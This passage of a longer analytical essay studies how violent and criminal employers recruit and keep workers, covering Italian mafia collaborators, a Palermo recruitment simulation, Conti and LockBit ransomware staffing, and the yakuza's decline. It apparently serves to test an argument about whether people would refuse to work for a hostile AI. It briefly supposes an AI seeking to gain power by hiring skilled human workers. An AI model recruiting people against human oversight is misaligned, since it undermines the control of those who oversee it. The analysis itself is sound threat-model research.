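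Since 1991 Italy has protected mafia members who testify, known as collaborators. Kinship seems to discourage members from testifying more than other ties do. Acconcia and colleagues report that only 95 of the 833 collaborators under protection at the end of 2008 came from the 'Ndrangheta, whose clans are built around families. The Sicilian mafia and the Camorra, the clans of the Naples region, each accounted for roughly a third.

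That difference has since shrunk. The table combines figures for about 2018 from Messina Antiusura (2022) with later ones from the Italian Interior Ministry's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025). The last column, from Messina Antiusura (2023), counts prisoners under the strict regime that Italy uses to cut mafia leaders off from their clans.

| Mafia | Collaborators under protection, about 2018 | Collaborators under protection, June 2024 | Prisoners under the strict regime, end of 2022 |
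|---|---|---|---|
| Camorra | over 500 | 237 | 242 |
| Cosa Nostra | 258 | 159 | 232 |
| 'Ndrangheta | just under 200 | 128 | 195 |

The 'Ndrangheta's share of all collaborators rose from 11% in 2008 to 17% in 2024. For every 100 of its members under the strict regime, the 'Ndrangheta had about 66 collaborators under state protection, and Cosa Nostra had 69. This ratio is a crude measure of loyalty because it depends as much on whom the police have pursued as on who is loyal. Still, it suggests that relatives will testify against each other once enough of them are facing prison.

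Kinship also limits growth. A clan has only so many relatives to recruit when its business expands, and they may lack skills it needs, such as accounting.

### What keeps members in

A recruit compares membership with his outside option, u, but a member who thinks of leaving has a worse alternative, u′ − X. Here u′ is the value of the legal life open to a man with his past, and X is the harm he expects the clan to do to him and his relatives. Mafias lower u′ and raise X, so a member may stay on terms that would not have persuaded him to join.

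Mafias keep members partly by threatening them and their relatives. Cosa Nostra kidnapped Giuseppe Di Matteo, the 12-year-old son of a member who had become a state witness, and in 1996 strangled him and dissolved his body in acid. Matteo Messina Denaro, one of the bosses convicted of the killing, spent 30 years in hiding before police caught him in January 2023. By March 2024, police had arrested 14 people on suspicion of helping him, but prosecutors still complained of complete silence around him (ANSA's *Total omerta about Messina Denaro continues* (2024)). People may have kept silent out of loyalty as much as fear, and outsiders cannot tell which.

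Shared guilt keeps members in without any threat. A man who killed someone to get in can't tell the police about the clan without admitting to the murder. His record also keeps him from getting legal work. The state helps collaborators under its protection look for jobs, but only 14 found work in 2024, although many of the others were probably in prison or too exposed to take a job.

Mafias also reward silence. Clans use extortion money to pay lawyers for imprisoned members and allowances to their families, and the money stops if the prisoner talks. The payments work like the promised cash that kept former fighters in Liberia away from mercenary work, since in both cases a man who breaks the terms loses future income. A clan with many members in prison also has a growing wage bill for men who bring in no money.

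Status matters most to the highest-ranking members. Bosses who refused to cooperate with the authorities said they were protecting their standing as men of honor. Some, such as Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, refused even under several life sentences. In the investigation that led to the Palermo arrests of February 2025, police recorded a less prominent member comparing Cosa Nostra to a lifelong marriage.

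Prison rarely ends mafia membership. In January 2025 police in Palermo arrested 19 Cosa Nostra men, including the boss Franco Bonura, in an operation against bosses who had left prison (ANSA, *Anti-mafia op in Palermo, released bosses re-arrested*, 2025).

Fear is good at stopping members from leaving or betraying the clan, because each is a single act that the clan will probably notice and can punish. It is much worse at getting them to take initiative, which is hard to measure. Forced labor has the same limit, and suits tasks whose results are easy to measure. A boss can check whether a member collected money from a shop, but not whether he would have found a corrupt customs officer if he had looked harder. If the boss punishes ventures that fail, members will stick to what they know. To get a member to find new business, a mafia has to offer him a share of the profit or a higher rank.

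### Paying members to betray

In 1991 the Italian government acted against several of these ties. A decree in January created a protection program for people endangered by their testimony, and another in May offered mafia members shorter sentences for useful information. Only a few members had followed Buscetta's example before then, but more than a thousand have cooperated since.

The program takes in relatives because the mafia threatens them. At the end of 2024 it covered 707 collaborators and 2,134 of their relatives, about three relatives each. They move to another part of Italy and receive cover documents, rent and a monthly allowance. A collaborator who leaves the program can get a lump sum worth up to five years of the allowance. According to the Italian Interior Ministry, collaborators and their families cost about €52 million in 2024.

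Acconcia and colleagues model the choice to testify, and a simplified version shows why the offer works better as more people accept it. Suppose a member faces a sentence of S years and has a chance q of conviction if he stays silent. If he talks, he serves a reduced sentence T, and he expects revenge that he would consider as bad as R years in prison. He talks if

qS > T + R

Let S be 20 years, T be 4 and R be 8. If a member's chance of conviction is 30%, he loses six years on average by staying silent and 12 by talking, so he says nothing. Police protection might lower R to 3, but he would still lose seven years by talking. Then another member testifies, and his own chance of conviction rises to 60%. He would now lose 12 years on average by staying silent, more than the seven he would lose by talking under protection, so he talks. His testimony raises the chance of conviction for everyone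 he names.

This fits Acconcia and colleagues' finding that members rarely cooperated before they were under investigation. It fits the top bosses less well. A man serving several life sentences has the most years to gain by cooperating, but in 2022 prison authorities lifted the strict regime for only two prisoners because they had started to cooperate, when roughly 730 were under it. However, The Local reported that, according to Palermo's chief prosecutor, two senior members became witnesses within a month after police broke up an attempt to revive the Commission in December 2018.

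Mafia murders in Italy fell from 719 in 1991 to 119 in 2007, while other murders in regions with little organized crime, bank robberies and ordinary kidnappings did not follow that pattern. In the early 1990s, prosecutors opened about one mafia case for every one that police reported to them, and later about two. For ordinary criminal associations, whose members could not get the shorter sentences, the ratio stayed near one.

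It is uncertain how much of this the 1991 laws caused. Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that their local data on prosecutions begin only in 1993, and that other changes in law enforcement may have come at the same time. In 1992 Cosa Nostra murdered the magistrates Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, and the state responded with a crackdown, including the strict prison regime. Murders also fell sharply in Reggio Calabria, the 'Ndrangheta's home province, although few 'Ndrangheta members had testified. A long war between the clans there ended in 1991. Acconcia and colleagues consider it unlikely that wars in four separate provinces all stopped at once, but murders could still have fallen for different reasons in different places.

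They also compare the number of bosses police arrested between 1995 and 2005 with the average number of people in the program over the same period. The two are positively related when measured against the number of people prosecuted for mafia association, which supports the idea that followers' testimony brings down leaders. But there are very few data points, and the causation could run the other way, since a clan is less frightening to betray when its boss is in prison.

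The offer of a shorter sentence may even have made joining more attractive. A recruit who knows he can trade information for a shorter sentence expects to lose less if police arrest him, so by the participation condition he will join for less pay. Acconcia and colleagues call this the "dark side" of leniency. In their model, a well-designed program still reduces crime, but nobody has measured the effect on recruitment.

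For the refusal argument, the Italian record suggests that people who knowingly join a hostile employer may still leave it long afterward. These men joined when the mafia's murders were public knowledge, and they left when the state could convict them and protect their children.

### Complaints about new recruits

On February 11, 2025, police raided Cosa Nostra in Palermo with 181 arrest warrants. The BBC's *Sicily's gangsters complain they can't get the staff* reports that in late 2023 investigators had recorded Giancarlo Romano, a rising figure in the Brancaccio district, complaining that the level of new members was low. Romano said that when police arrested a man and he turned informer, they just arrested the next one.

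Romano also complained that members were content to sell small bars of hashish, while their predecessors had gone to prison for life over shiploads. He advised an aspiring mafioso to go to school, get to know doctors and lawyers, and learn from the *Godfather* films. Romano was shot dead in February 2024, apparently in a dispute over extortion from online gambling.

His complaint fits the model of betrayal. Selection takes years, but mass arrests leave vacancies that a clan needs to fill in months. If the clan observes recruits for less time, it admits more people who will later testify, which leads to more arrests. But the wiretaps alone are weak evidence of decline, because older members of many organizations think standards have fallen. Global Initiative (2025), a research network on organized crime, also describes veterans who hoped to restore Cosa Nostra's former importance.

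Cosa Nostra has not run out of people. Half of those arrested in February were in their twenties or thirties. In June, police acted against 29 more suspects linked to the Porta Nuova clan, 13 of whom were already in custody for other offenses, according to LaPresse's *Mafia blow to Palermo's Cosa Nostra* (2025). Maurizio de Lucia, the prosecutor in charge, called the organization "alive and present". Japan's yakuza, whose membership has shrunk for years, are a clearer case of a mafia that cannot replace its members.

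### Simulating recruitment in Palermo

Because governments cannot test policies against the mafia on one half of a city and not the other, *Recruitment into Organized Crime* (Calderoni, Campedelli and colleagues, 2021) simulates a town of 3,000 people, using statistics on households, schools, jobs and crime from Palermo and the rest of Sicily. Each person has ties to relatives inside and outside their household, schoolmates, workmates, friends and past accomplices. Over 30 years, people marry, find jobs, have children and die, and some commit crimes.

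Whether a person joins the mafia depends on their probability of committing a crime and the share of mafia members among their contacts. For a man aged 18 to 24, the probability of committing a crime starts at about 30% a year, including unreported crimes. Unemployment multiplies the odds by 1.3, and having criminals as at least half of his friends and workmates multiplies them by 1.8. When a member starts a crime that needs accomplices, he tends to choose people who are close to him and for whom both the probability and the share are high. Anyone he chooses immediately becomes a member for life.

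Calderoni and colleagues simulated four policies and compared each with a simulation in which nothing changed. Two policies keep the number of arrests the same but direct more of them at particular members. One targets the best-connected members, and the other targets "facilitators", people such as accountants whose skills the mafia needs. The third separates children aged 12 to 18 from mafia fathers and supports the children and their mothers, similar to the practice of a juvenile court in Calabria. The fourth helps schoolchildren who are most likely to commit crimes finish school and make law-abiding friends. The ranges in the table come from four versions of the analysis.

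| Policy | New recruits | Average membership |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest more leaders | 16–18% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Arrest more facilitators | 12–15% fewer | 3–4% fewer |
| Separate children from mafia fathers | 6–10% fewer, not statistically significant | 4–5% fewer |
| Help schoolchildren at risk | 8–17% fewer, significant in two of the four versions | 2–5% fewer |

The effects are small in absolute terms. The simulated mafia averages 9.7 members, and arresting more leaders reduces that by 0.8, a difference that could be chance. Each scenario ran 60 times, but the published margins of error are about as narrow as if every simulated month were an independent experiment. Months in the same run are not independent, because a group with ten members in March will usually still have about ten in April. Membership typically varied by about four people between runs and months, so 60 runs are too few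 to be sure that a gap of 0.8 is real.

The researchers also admit that their model's rule that one shared crime makes a person a member may be too broad for groups that observe candidates first. The model includes only one mafia, so it cannot show whether removing leaders would start a war between rivals. The researchers think such a war is unlikely in Palermo, where years of arrests of leaders have led to little new violence.

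Calderoni and colleagues also left costs, benefits and values out of the simulation because there is little evidence on how individuals decide to join. A person in the model joins when a member picks him as an accomplice, and cannot refuse on moral grounds. The simulation can therefore suggest how recruitment spreads through contacts in a town, but not how many people in Palermo would turn the mafia down.

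## How ransomware groups hire skilled people

A ransomware group can hire a programmer after one interview by chat, while a mafia may watch a candidate for years. Ransomware groups are openly criminal and can shut down a hospital from another country. But they are not violent in the way cartels are, and a programmer who quits has little reason to fear for his life, so they are poor evidence on whether people would work for an employer that kills. They are better evidence on skilled workers, whom a hostile AI would also need and who could usually earn a decent living legally.

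A ransomware attack takes several kinds of skill. Hackers break into a company's network, often with a stolen password, and then gain administrator access. They copy confidential files and run a program that encrypts the originals, which makes them unreadable without a key. Negotiators offer to sell the victim the key and threaten to publish the copied files if it refuses. Programmers write the software and keep changing it so that antivirus products don't recognize it, and system administrators run the group's servers.

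The fullest record of a ransomware group's staff is the leaked internal chats of Conti, one of the largest such groups of 2020 and 2021. In May 2021 Conti attacked Ireland's public health service, which had to cancel many outpatient clinics and needed four months to restore its computers, at an estimated cost of more than $600 million. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its full support for the Russian government. Two days later an anonymous account began publishing the chats, about 168,700 messages covering twenty months.

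### A criminal group with a personnel department

Conti was organized like a software company. The journalist Brian Krebs's blog, Krebs on Security (2022), describes separate departments, with their own budgets and managers, for programmers, testers, system administrators, hackers and reverse engineers, who take apart other people's software to see how it works. *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022), a report by the Israeli security company KELA, also describes researchers who looked up a victim's revenue so that Conti could set the ransom, and callers who phoned the victim's managers to frighten them. A leader known as Stern approved spending, and a manager known as Mango handled much of the payroll.

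Some of this work needed more patience than skill. Testers had to check Conti's software against each new version of Microsoft's antivirus program, which was updated about every four hours. The manager in charge told a new tester that the job was "generally not difficult, but monotonous", and that he could hope for promotion.

Conti had trouble finding enough people. In May 2021 Stern wanted to hire 100 more programmers before the summer holidays ended, but the group's rules forbade advertising programming jobs on public websites, where an advertisement would leave a trace. According to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022), the recruiters bought software that gave them unauthorized access to CVs on headhunter.ru, a large Russian job site, and emailed people who looked suitable. They removed candidates' names before passing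 the CVs to their future managers, though they sometimes forgot.

The group also used hacker forums. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States in May 2021, the main Russian-language forums banned ransomware advertisements. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, concluded that Conti was behind a series of forum posts that summer seeking programmers, web designers and business analysts for large IT projects. In late 2021 a user called JordanConti recruited openly on a new forum that allowed ransomware advertisements, asking for hackers who could get past particular security products and people who could write convincing scam emails to Americans.

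Nobody published the number of replies to JordanConti, but a rival's advertisement provides some evidence of interest in such work. The ransomware group REvil deposited a million dollars in bitcoin on a forum to show that it was rich, and advertised for recruits in the discussion that followed. Many people replied and posted their contact details publicly, and Conti's recruiters used those details to send them job offers. These applicants knew they were approaching criminals, but most of them probably belonged to the hacking world already, so their replies don't show how willing programmers in general would be.

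Conti had two other sources of recruits. An employee who recommended a programmer received a bonus equal to the programmer's second salary payment if the programmer stayed for more than a month. One hacker, who had tested companies' defenses for a living, broke into Conti's chat server to ask Stern for a job.

### What Conti paid

The three main studies of the chats agree roughly on ordinary pay and less well on how many people received it.

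| Source | Staff | Monthly payroll | Monthly pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krebs on Security | 62 on July 18, 2021, and 87 on July 30 | not given | mostly $1,000 to $2,000 |
| KELA | more than 100 in July 2021 | $164,800 | about $1,800 |
| Gray and colleagues | 81 in the teams under Mango | $146,294 | about $1,800, by division |

KELA's figures don't quite fit together, since $164,800 split among more than 100 people is less than $1,650 each. At $1,800 each, it would pay about 92 people. The headcounts may differ because Conti hired and fired so quickly, or because the chats mix the main team with smaller ones.

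The evidence on better-paid staff is less consistent. Mango wrote that some programmers earned $5,000 to $10,000 a month. Gray and colleagues found that 419 of the bitcoin addresses workers had given for their pay had received $21.9 million. The average of about $52,000 per address equals 29 months of pay at $1,800, but the chats cover only 20 months. Either many people earned far more than $1,800 a month or the addresses also received other money, such as shares of ransoms. Addresses belonging to a manager called Tramp had received $1.2 million, Mango's had received $470,000, and those of a developer called Baget had received $400,000. Negotiators earned a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransom, according to Check Point Research.

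Most of the staff probably earned only a small wage premium. The average Russian wage in 2021 was a little under $800 a month by official figures, but programmers usually earned well above that. When Conti advertised jobs at $2,000 a month in July 2021, Mango reported that potential recruits were complaining on the forums that the group was "recruiting galley slaves".

Modest pay could be enough to meet the participation condition because a Conti programmer ran almost no risk of death on the job and, as long as he stayed in Russia, little risk of prison. He therefore needed much less compensation than a gunman. Still, Russian authorities arrested 14 members of REvil in January 2022. Some Conti staff told colleagues that they were afraid and wanted to get out, while others wrote that the job had made their dreams come true.

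Like the Jalisco cartel, Conti apparently had the money to raise wages but did not think it worthwhile. Gray and colleagues cite an estimate by the blockchain company Chainalysis that the group took $180 million in ransoms in 2021. The payroll for Mango's teams was about $1.8 million a year, or 1% of that. Even if Conti's partners took four-fifths of the ransoms, the payroll was about 5% of what Conti kept. Conti fined programmers who underperformed and spent the fines on an employee-of-the-month bonus worth half a salary.

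### Workers who did not know, and workers who stayed

Some of Conti's programmers thought they had a legal job. In one online interview, a manager told a candidate that the company's main business was "software for pentesters". Companies pay pentesters, or penetration testers, to hack into their systems and look for weaknesses, so this was a plausible reason to write hacking tools. A recruiter told another candidate that the work was remote and "specific" in nature, and said he knew nothing more himself.

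One developer, Zulas, probably wrote the control system for Trickbot, a program that gave Conti its initial access to many victims' computers. He was proud of his work and gave his manager his real name. When the manager remarked that half the world had seen the project, Zulas didn't understand, and the manager told him the project was an advertising analytics system.

Many workers had reason to be suspicious. They asked why they were paid in cryptocurrency, why they could talk only over encrypted chat, and why nobody would tell them the company's name. Managers gave vague answers, and some of those who asked kept working. Unlike deceived cartel recruits, they could have quit at any time by logging off.

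Stern told a colleague that a programmer might write one module for months without understanding the whole project. When the programmer worked out what he was really working on, Conti offered him a raise. By then he had seen that nothing bad happened to him, so only moral objections would make him go through the trouble of quitting. Stern implied that most people stayed.

This is the closest thing in the record to a test of the refusal argument's third premise, that nearly everyone who learns the truth would refuse. The workers were skilled, had other options, and learned the truth about their employer after joining. But Stern was describing his own management and gave no numbers. His account would leave out people who suspected the truth early and quietly left, and he had already chosen whom to tell. The raise also came after the programmer had grown used to the job, and that timing may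 matter more than the size of the raise.

Distance from their victims made the harm easier for ransomware workers to ignore. *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026) compares Conti with two other large groups, LockBit and BlackCat, and reviews research on how ransomware criminals justify themselves. The criminals tell themselves that the victim deserved it, that nobody was really hurt, or that other people do worse. Conti had a rule against attacking health care. When a senior developer reminded a colleague of it, the colleague replied that his target, a sports clinic, had no resuscitation unit and was insured. The rule did little to restrain the group, which also attacked the Irish health service.

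### Turnover

Conti kept its managers but lost many of its junior staff. It paid wages on the 1st and 15th of the month and officially had a five-day week, but workers complained of going days without sleep while managers ignored their requests for time off. Rival groups openly approached some of the best staff, and on several occasions Conti dismissed many employees at once after security breaches. According to Krebs on Security, turnover among low-level workers was so high that the group had to recruit constantly.

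In *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026) divided twenty months of Conti's messages into four periods and ranked the accounts in each by activity. The busiest quarter of the accounts appeared early in each period and stayed active, while the others kept appearing for the first time throughout. To check whether these were quiet people who had been there all along, the researchers shuffled the order of the conversations within each period. New accounts soon stopped appearing in the shuffled record, but in the real one they kept appearing, often in bursts.

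The server had 320 active accounts between late January and December 2021, while Conti's payroll covered between 62 and roughly 100 people. Staff turnover alone doesn't explain the difference, because some accounts belonged to outside partners and one person could have several. The figures fit a group with a stable core and a large, changing fringe.

High turnover at $1,800 a month shows that many people were willing to take the job but didn't want to keep it. Most of the complaints that Krebs and Check Point report are about boredom, exhaustion and low pay. But people who left because of the harm the work caused had little reason to tell their managers, so the chats can't show how many left for that reason.

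### Affiliates

Many of the people who carry out ransomware attacks are affiliates, hackers who use a group's software and give the group a share of each ransom instead of drawing a salary from it. Gray and colleagues examined 32 bitcoin addresses that had received ransoms for the ransomware group Conti. At 17 of them, the money was immediately split in two by an exact percentage. Conti's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%.

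In December 2021 a heating and air-conditioning supplier agreed to pay Conti $500,000. An affiliate on the usual terms would keep 80% of such a ransom, or $400,000, which is more than 18 years' pay at Conti's average salary. He might have to share it with a hacker who specializes in breaking into networks and selling the access. KELA found one who asked Conti for 35% of the ransom for an administrator's account and 15% for an ordinary user's.

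The typical affiliate earns far less. After British police gained control of LockBit's systems in 2024, the National Crime Agency reported that 114 of the 194 affiliates who had used the group's services appeared to have received no ransom. This is tournament pay, as in the Chicago gang, except that many of these affiliates had also paid to join.

Affiliates also have to trust criminals to pay them. In August 2021 a Conti affiliate published the group's training manuals, apparently because Conti was slow to pay affiliates the $1,500 a month it had promised. In March 2024 BlackCat's operators shut down and, according to the affiliate who said he had attacked the American payments company Change Healthcare, kept the company's ransom of about $22 million. The stolen data then turned up with another group, RansomHub, which suggests that the affiliate had found a new partner within weeks.

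### What happened when groups were exposed

Conti retired its name in spring 2022, although Check Point Research had called it "Too Big To Fail" that March and expected it to recover. The leak was one of several causes. Stern had gone silent in mid-January, wages were arriving late, and a few days before the leak a manager had told everyone to take two or three months off. Conti's declaration of support for Russia had also made victims nervous about paying, since payments might violate sanctions.

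Accounts of who leaked the chats differ. Gray and colleagues describe a Ukrainian security researcher, Phipps and Nurse report a belief that it was a disgruntled affiliate, and Cornell and colleagues write of an apparent insider. If the leaker worked with Conti, he tolerated its attacks on hospitals abroad but turned against the group when it backed a war on his own country. Either way, one determined opponent with access to the server did more damage than the many workers who resigned.

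The American government then went after individuals. In May 2022 it offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's members, and in August it asked about five managers in particular, including Tramp. In February 2023 the United States and Britain sanctioned seven people from Trickbot, a group that overlapped with Conti. Sanctions freeze a person's foreign assets and make it illegal for many victims to pay him, but they don't get him arrested if he stays in Russia.

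Tramp's later career suggests that the effect was limited. The group Black Basta appeared in April 2022, and security researchers believe that its leader and several other members came from Conti. In February 2025 somebody published about 200,000 of Black Basta's internal messages, and researchers who read them identified the leader as Tramp. The leaker said they did it because the group had attacked Russian banks. Black Basta soon stopped listing victims. The security company Trend Micro found signs that some of its members had moved to another group, Cactus.

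Police did more damage to LockBit than the leak did to Conti. In February 2024, agencies from 12 countries seized LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos, and police later identified its leader and several affiliates. The National Crime Agency counted 69 active affiliates by May, down from 194. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a Chainalysis estimate that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80% that year.

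Castaño and colleagues analyzed the database behind LockBit's website for affiliates, which a hacker published in May 2025. LockBit had labelled 62 of the 75 users "newbie" and only five "verified". Judging by their usernames, at least seven had been with LockBit before the police operation. To find recruits, the group had started a cheap entry scheme with a $777 fee. So LockBit could still attract people, but mostly beginners. Experienced affiliates had little reason to return to a brand that police had infiltrated and whose leader was under sanctions.

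Those who stayed also earned less, though the evidence is second-hand. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the average payout for LockBit affiliates was about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, and attributes the figures to Chainalysis.

If police expose a ransomware group, or sanctions stop its victims from paying, an affiliate can take his skills to another group, rent its software and keep roughly the same share of the ransom. A group that loses its name has to rebuild its reputation for handing over the decryption key after payment, which victims care about. Exposure therefore breaks up brands more easily than it reduces the number of people willing to work for them. For this reason, Phipps and Nurse recommend attacking a group's reputation, its network of affiliates and its key members' anonymity together.

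### Ransomware in late 2026

The market these operations left behind has many small groups. Check Point counted 2,830 victims between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). Comparitech, another research company, counted 2,627 for the same months and also called it a record (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

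Check Point found 117 groups claiming victims, up from 91 in the previous quarter. Of the 117, 51 had been inactive the quarter before, including 42 that had never claimed a victim. That means only 66 of the earlier 91 were still active, so about a quarter had stopped claiming victims within three months. The ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 71% at the start of the year to 49% by the third quarter, and LockBit dropped out of the top ten. Palmer reports in *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (2026) that the security company Black Kite also sees more than one new group a week.

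These counts are an imperfect measure of labor. They rely on the groups' claims on their own websites, which mostly name victims who have not paid, so a fall in payments could raise the count without any more attacks. Many of the 42 new groups may be old ones under new names, and nobody counts the hackers themselves. Still, a shortage of affiliates should have led to fewer attacks, and there is no sign of a shortage.

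Falling payment rates have not driven hackers away either. Nearly 80% of the incidents that the ransomware response company Coveware handled between July and September ended without payment, according to its *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Victims who paid gave $1,025,278 on average, 45% less than in the previous quarter, though the median rose 167% to $400,000. If a fifth of victims pay about $1 million on average, an attack brings in roughly $200,000 on average, of which an affiliate with an 80% share would get $160,000. Coveware's clients can afford professional help and are probably richer than most victims, so the true average is likely much lower. Even so, a hacker needs only an occasional success to earn more than a Conti salary.

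Some hackers now work alone. Coveware attributes 6% of its cases to "lone wolves", the same share as the most active group on its list. Others have dropped the programming work. The Silent Ransom Group, also known as Luna Moth, mostly steals files and threatens to publish them without encrypting anything, so it no longer needs the many testers and programmers that Conti employed.

### Paying people on the spot

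Ransomware groups also look for employees who will let them into their employers' systems. In July 2025 someone who claimed to represent the group Medusa offered Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, 15% of a future ransom, and later 25%, for access to his work laptop. Tidy refused and told the BBC.

In December 2025 two American security professionals pleaded guilty to extortion conspiracy. One had managed responses to cyberattacks and the other had negotiated with ransomware groups on behalf of victims. In 2023 they and a third man worked as BlackCat affiliates, giving the group 20% of what they extorted, and obtained about $1.2 million from one victim. If the three split the rest equally, each made about $320,000. The two who pleaded guilty had good legal jobs and knew from their work how much harm such attacks do. We can't tell from two cases how common such people are, but an employer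 who needs only a few could find them.

The Silent Ransom Group's leaked chats, which an unidentified source published in October 2026, offer a rare view of hiring for in-person work. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, reports that the group recruited people in the United States to walk into law firms, pose as IT staff and copy files onto a flash drive. The FBI had already warned of the tactic. In its records, the group claims settlements of roughly $200 million from dozens of firms, but nobody has verified the figure.

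Recruiters bought advertisements on the messaging service Telegram for couriers, security guards and nightclub promoters. They gave some recruits paid trial tasks first, and one member proposed explaining the whole scheme only "to those who we trust fully". The group's leader estimated that one recruit in ten was usable. Some disappeared with the money, and others backed out at the office entrance.

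The group compensated for inexperienced staff by dividing the work and giving callers a script, so that a caller needed nerve but little technical knowledge. Check Point's researchers found in files from the same leak that, in telephone attacks, one person talked to the victim while another operated the victim's computer. The caller's script included prepared replies for a suspicious victim, according to *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (Palmer, 2026).

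The failure rate of nine in ten probably reflects fear of arrest as much as conscience. The agents faced American police and a receptionist's questions, while the people directing them were in Russia. The members also discussed tracking agents who might steal or go to the FBI, and forming a "punishment" group to intimidate them. Martin found no evidence that they carried this out. A group that pays well can tolerate getting one usable recruit in ten as long as advertisements are cheap and most failures do no damage, but each failure at a law firm leaves a witness. One channel's name suggests that police had caught an agent in Chicago.

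## Where recruitment was cut: Japan and El Salvador

When police exposed LockBit, its affiliates could take their skills elsewhere, and ransomware attacks kept rising. Japan and El Salvador have done far more damage to well-known criminal employers. Japan's yakuza have lost almost four-fifths of their members since 2009, and El Salvador's street gangs largely stopped functioning within a year of a crackdown that began in March 2022. These two cases best support the claim that an openly violent employer can run out of workers. In Japan, though, a different kind of criminal group has since found plenty of workers.

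### Syndicates with a street address

The yakuza are Japan's traditional crime syndicates. The constitution protects freedom of association, so it is legal to run a syndicate or join one. Nagasaki Prefectural Police (2026) publish a list of the main syndicates that gives each one's head office, boss and number of members. The largest, the Yamaguchi-gumi, has about 3,100 full members and an address in Kobe. The next two largest have offices in central Tokyo.

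The syndicates made money from gambling, methamphetamine, protection payments, high-interest loans and a share of construction contracts. They also settled disputes for people who found the courts slow. They operated fairly openly. In the summer of 2009, members of the Kodo-kai, a Yamaguchi-gumi affiliate, made themselves visible to television cameras at a sumo tournament in Nagoya. The website Japan Subculture reports that within hours police officials began discussing how to weaken the Kodo-kai.

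A Japanese law in force since 1992 lets the authorities designate a syndicate if it has a hierarchy, uses violence to make money and has members with criminal records. Police can then order its members to stop particular activities, and they issued 1,118 such orders in 2024. The law does not ban membership.

The prefectures went further with the yakuza exclusion ordinances, which they began to pass around 2010 and which covered the whole country by October 2011, according to Gendai ismedia's *30 years from the Bōtaihō (Anti-yakuza law)* (2023). The ordinances mainly regulate people and companies outside the yakuza, forbidding them to give the yakuza any benefit that may help their activities (Hoshino and Kamada, *Enforcement against Organized Crime Fosters Illegal Markets*, 2020). A bar may not pay a syndicate for protection, a landlord may not rent it an office, and an insurer may not cover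 it. Businesses that break the rules risk penalties.

Companies then wrote the exclusion into their contracts. Banks, phone companies and landlords ask customers to declare that they have no yakuza ties, and a member who signs anyway commits fraud. Nagano Prefectural Police's *暴力団の現状と対策* (2026), a leaflet on the state of the yakuza, reports that officers arrested the head of one local affiliate for playing at a golf course that bans members, and senior members of another for buying a private pension. A man who left his syndicate in 2013 told The Daily Beast, in *Where Have Japan's Yakuza Gone?*, that he could not get insurance, a bank account or a gym membership. He could no longer collect protection money either, so he couldn't pay his syndicate dues.

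The sociologist Hirosue, in *No Way Out*, describes "five-year clauses" that typically treat a former yakuza member as a current one for five years after he quits. During that time he still can't open a bank account or rent a home in his own name.

The ordinances made the participation condition harder to meet by cutting members' income and making daily life more difficult, even for those never arrested. They probably deterred recruits more than they drove out members, because a 20-year-old who stays away keeps his bank account, while a 50-year-old who quits has to wait five years to get his back. The average age of a syndicate's members will therefore tend to rise.

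### From 184,100 members to 17,600

Police figures count both full members and associates, people who work with a syndicate or supply it without belonging to it.

| Year | Yakuza members and associates |
|---|---|
| 1963 (peak) | 184,100 |
| 1992 | over 90,000 |
| 2004 | 87,000 |
| 2010 | 78,600 |
| 2018 | 30,500 |
| 2025 | 17,600 |

The 2025 total included 9,400 full members. News On Japan's *Osaka Gang Membership Falls From 10,000 to 1,000* describes an even steeper drop in Osaka.

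The syndicates had lost about half of their peak membership before any of these laws existed. Japan's economy boomed for much of that period while police pursued the bosses, and the two effects are hard to separate. Membership fell by only a few thousand between 1992 and 2004, which does not support the news site Tokyo Reporter's claim that the decline sped up after the 1992 law. It fell by 2,300 in 2010 and by 8,300 in 2011, when the last prefectures brought in their ordinances.

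Police also name the rising age of members as a cause. According to the Ministry of Justice's annual crime report, *令和７年版 犯罪白書* (2025), 47% of the yakuza-linked people who entered prison in 2024 were 50 or older and 11% were in their twenties, though the ages of prisoners may differ from those of members in general. But age is a weak explanation, because a syndicate that still attracted 20-year-olds would not be aging much.

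Japan's shortage of young people seems too small to explain the syndicates' decline. The number of people in their twenties fell by less than a tenth between 2010 and 2020, while the syndicates lost 61% of their people between 2010 and 2018. Analysts told the German broadcaster DW that fewer young people now see the yakuza as an enviable career. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why they changed their minds.

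Imprisonment explains little of the yakuza's decline. In 2024, 588 yakuza-linked people entered prison, about 3% of the 18,800 members and associates. The imprisonment rate in the model of Mexican cartel size is almost the same. Killings are rare too, since police recorded only three clashes between syndicates in 2024. A cartel could grow despite losing members to prison at this rate, so the difference between the yakuza and a growing cartel must lie mostly in how many people join and how many leave.

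That makes lost income and exclusion the most likely cause, though their share of the decline is uncertain. Prefectures adopted the ordinances at different times, so Hoshino and Kamada compared changes in prefectures that already had one with changes in those that did not. They attribute about 26% of the recent fall in membership to the ordinances. The method can't detect anything that affected all prefectures at once, such as the banks' national rules, so the full effect of exclusion could be larger. A senior police official told the magazine Friday that the Tokyo ordinance made many members quit, but police have a reason to credit the policy.

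Some of the fall may also be due to police undercounting members. Full membership dropped by about 17,900 between 2010 and 2016, while Hirosue reports only about 4,170 formal departures since the ordinances began. The others died, left without telling the police, or stayed in secret. Exclusion gives members a strong reason to hide their membership.

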